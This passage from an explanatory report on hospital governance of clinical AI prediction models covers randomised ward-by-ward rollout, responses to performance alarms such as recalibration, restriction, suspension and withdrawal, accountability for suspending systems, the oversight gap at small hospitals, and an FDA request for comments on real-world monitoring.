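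Better evidence needs a comparison group. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends randomisation where feasible and other methods of causal inference in routine use. One practical design is to switch the model on in one ward at a time, in random order, while it runs silently in the others. Outcomes in the silent wards show patients' risk without the model's influence, and comparing them with outcomes in the other wards shows whether the model helps. Once every ward has the model, a hospital could keep a comparison group by withholding a small random share of alerts. This would be reasonable while the alerts' benefit is still in doubt, although withholding a treatment known to save lives would be hard to defend.

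### Recalibrating, restricting and withdrawing

An alarm should start an investigation, and the response depends on the cause. If the model still ranks patients well, the hospital can recalibrate it after ruling out treatment effects as the cause. If the fault affects only one scanner or group of patients, the hospital can stop using the model for that scanner or group and keep using it for the rest. If inputs are wrong or missing, or AUROC has fallen sharply, the hospital should suspend the model until it finds the cause. It makes sense to withdraw the model permanently if it still has a lower net benefit after repair than treating everyone or no one, or if the vendor won't supply the data needed to check it.

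Suspending a system returns its work to clinicians. In the earlier example, a selective system answered 600 of every 1,000 cases, and clinicians would have to take those 600 back the same day. The evidence file should include a plan for this, because a hospital that can't cope without a system will be slow to suspend it.

It must also be clear who decides whether a system is used. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI held more than one group or person accountable for evaluating it. ASTP/ONC compares this with banking, where the staff who use a model, a risk team and internal auditors each check it. Several checks are useful, but someone must also be able to act quickly outside working hours. A sensible arrangement is to let one named person, such as the clinical safety officer, suspend a system at once, and to have the committee decide whether to reinstate it. The department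 that asked for the system should give evidence but not have the final vote. If the model is an authorised medical device, the manufacturer rather than the hospital may have to fix it, ideally under a change control plan.

Many hospitals lack the staff to approve and monitor models this way. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a systematic review from October 2026, finds that a small number of well-resourced institutions have most of the capacity to oversee AI. Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 86% of those in larger systems, but staff at the independent hospitals that do use it have fewer colleagues to share the work with. Stanford HAI notes that proper monitoring can be costly and that many AI tools won't save hospitals money, and it wants payment rules to support monitoring. Runquist suggests a tiered approach for small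 hospitals. A small hospital could also buy only systems that a larger partner monitors, and send that partner its own patients' outcomes. If it can do neither, it should not use a model for decisions in which a wrong probability could seriously harm a patient.

In September 2025, the FDA requested comments by 1 December on how to measure the performance of AI devices in the real world. It asked which measures people use, where the data come from, how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance, and what should trigger a response when performance declines. The request proposed no new requirements. The question about data may be the hardest to answer. The manufacturer can change the model but the hospital holds the data on patient outcomes, so neither can keep the model calibrated unless their contract requires them to share.
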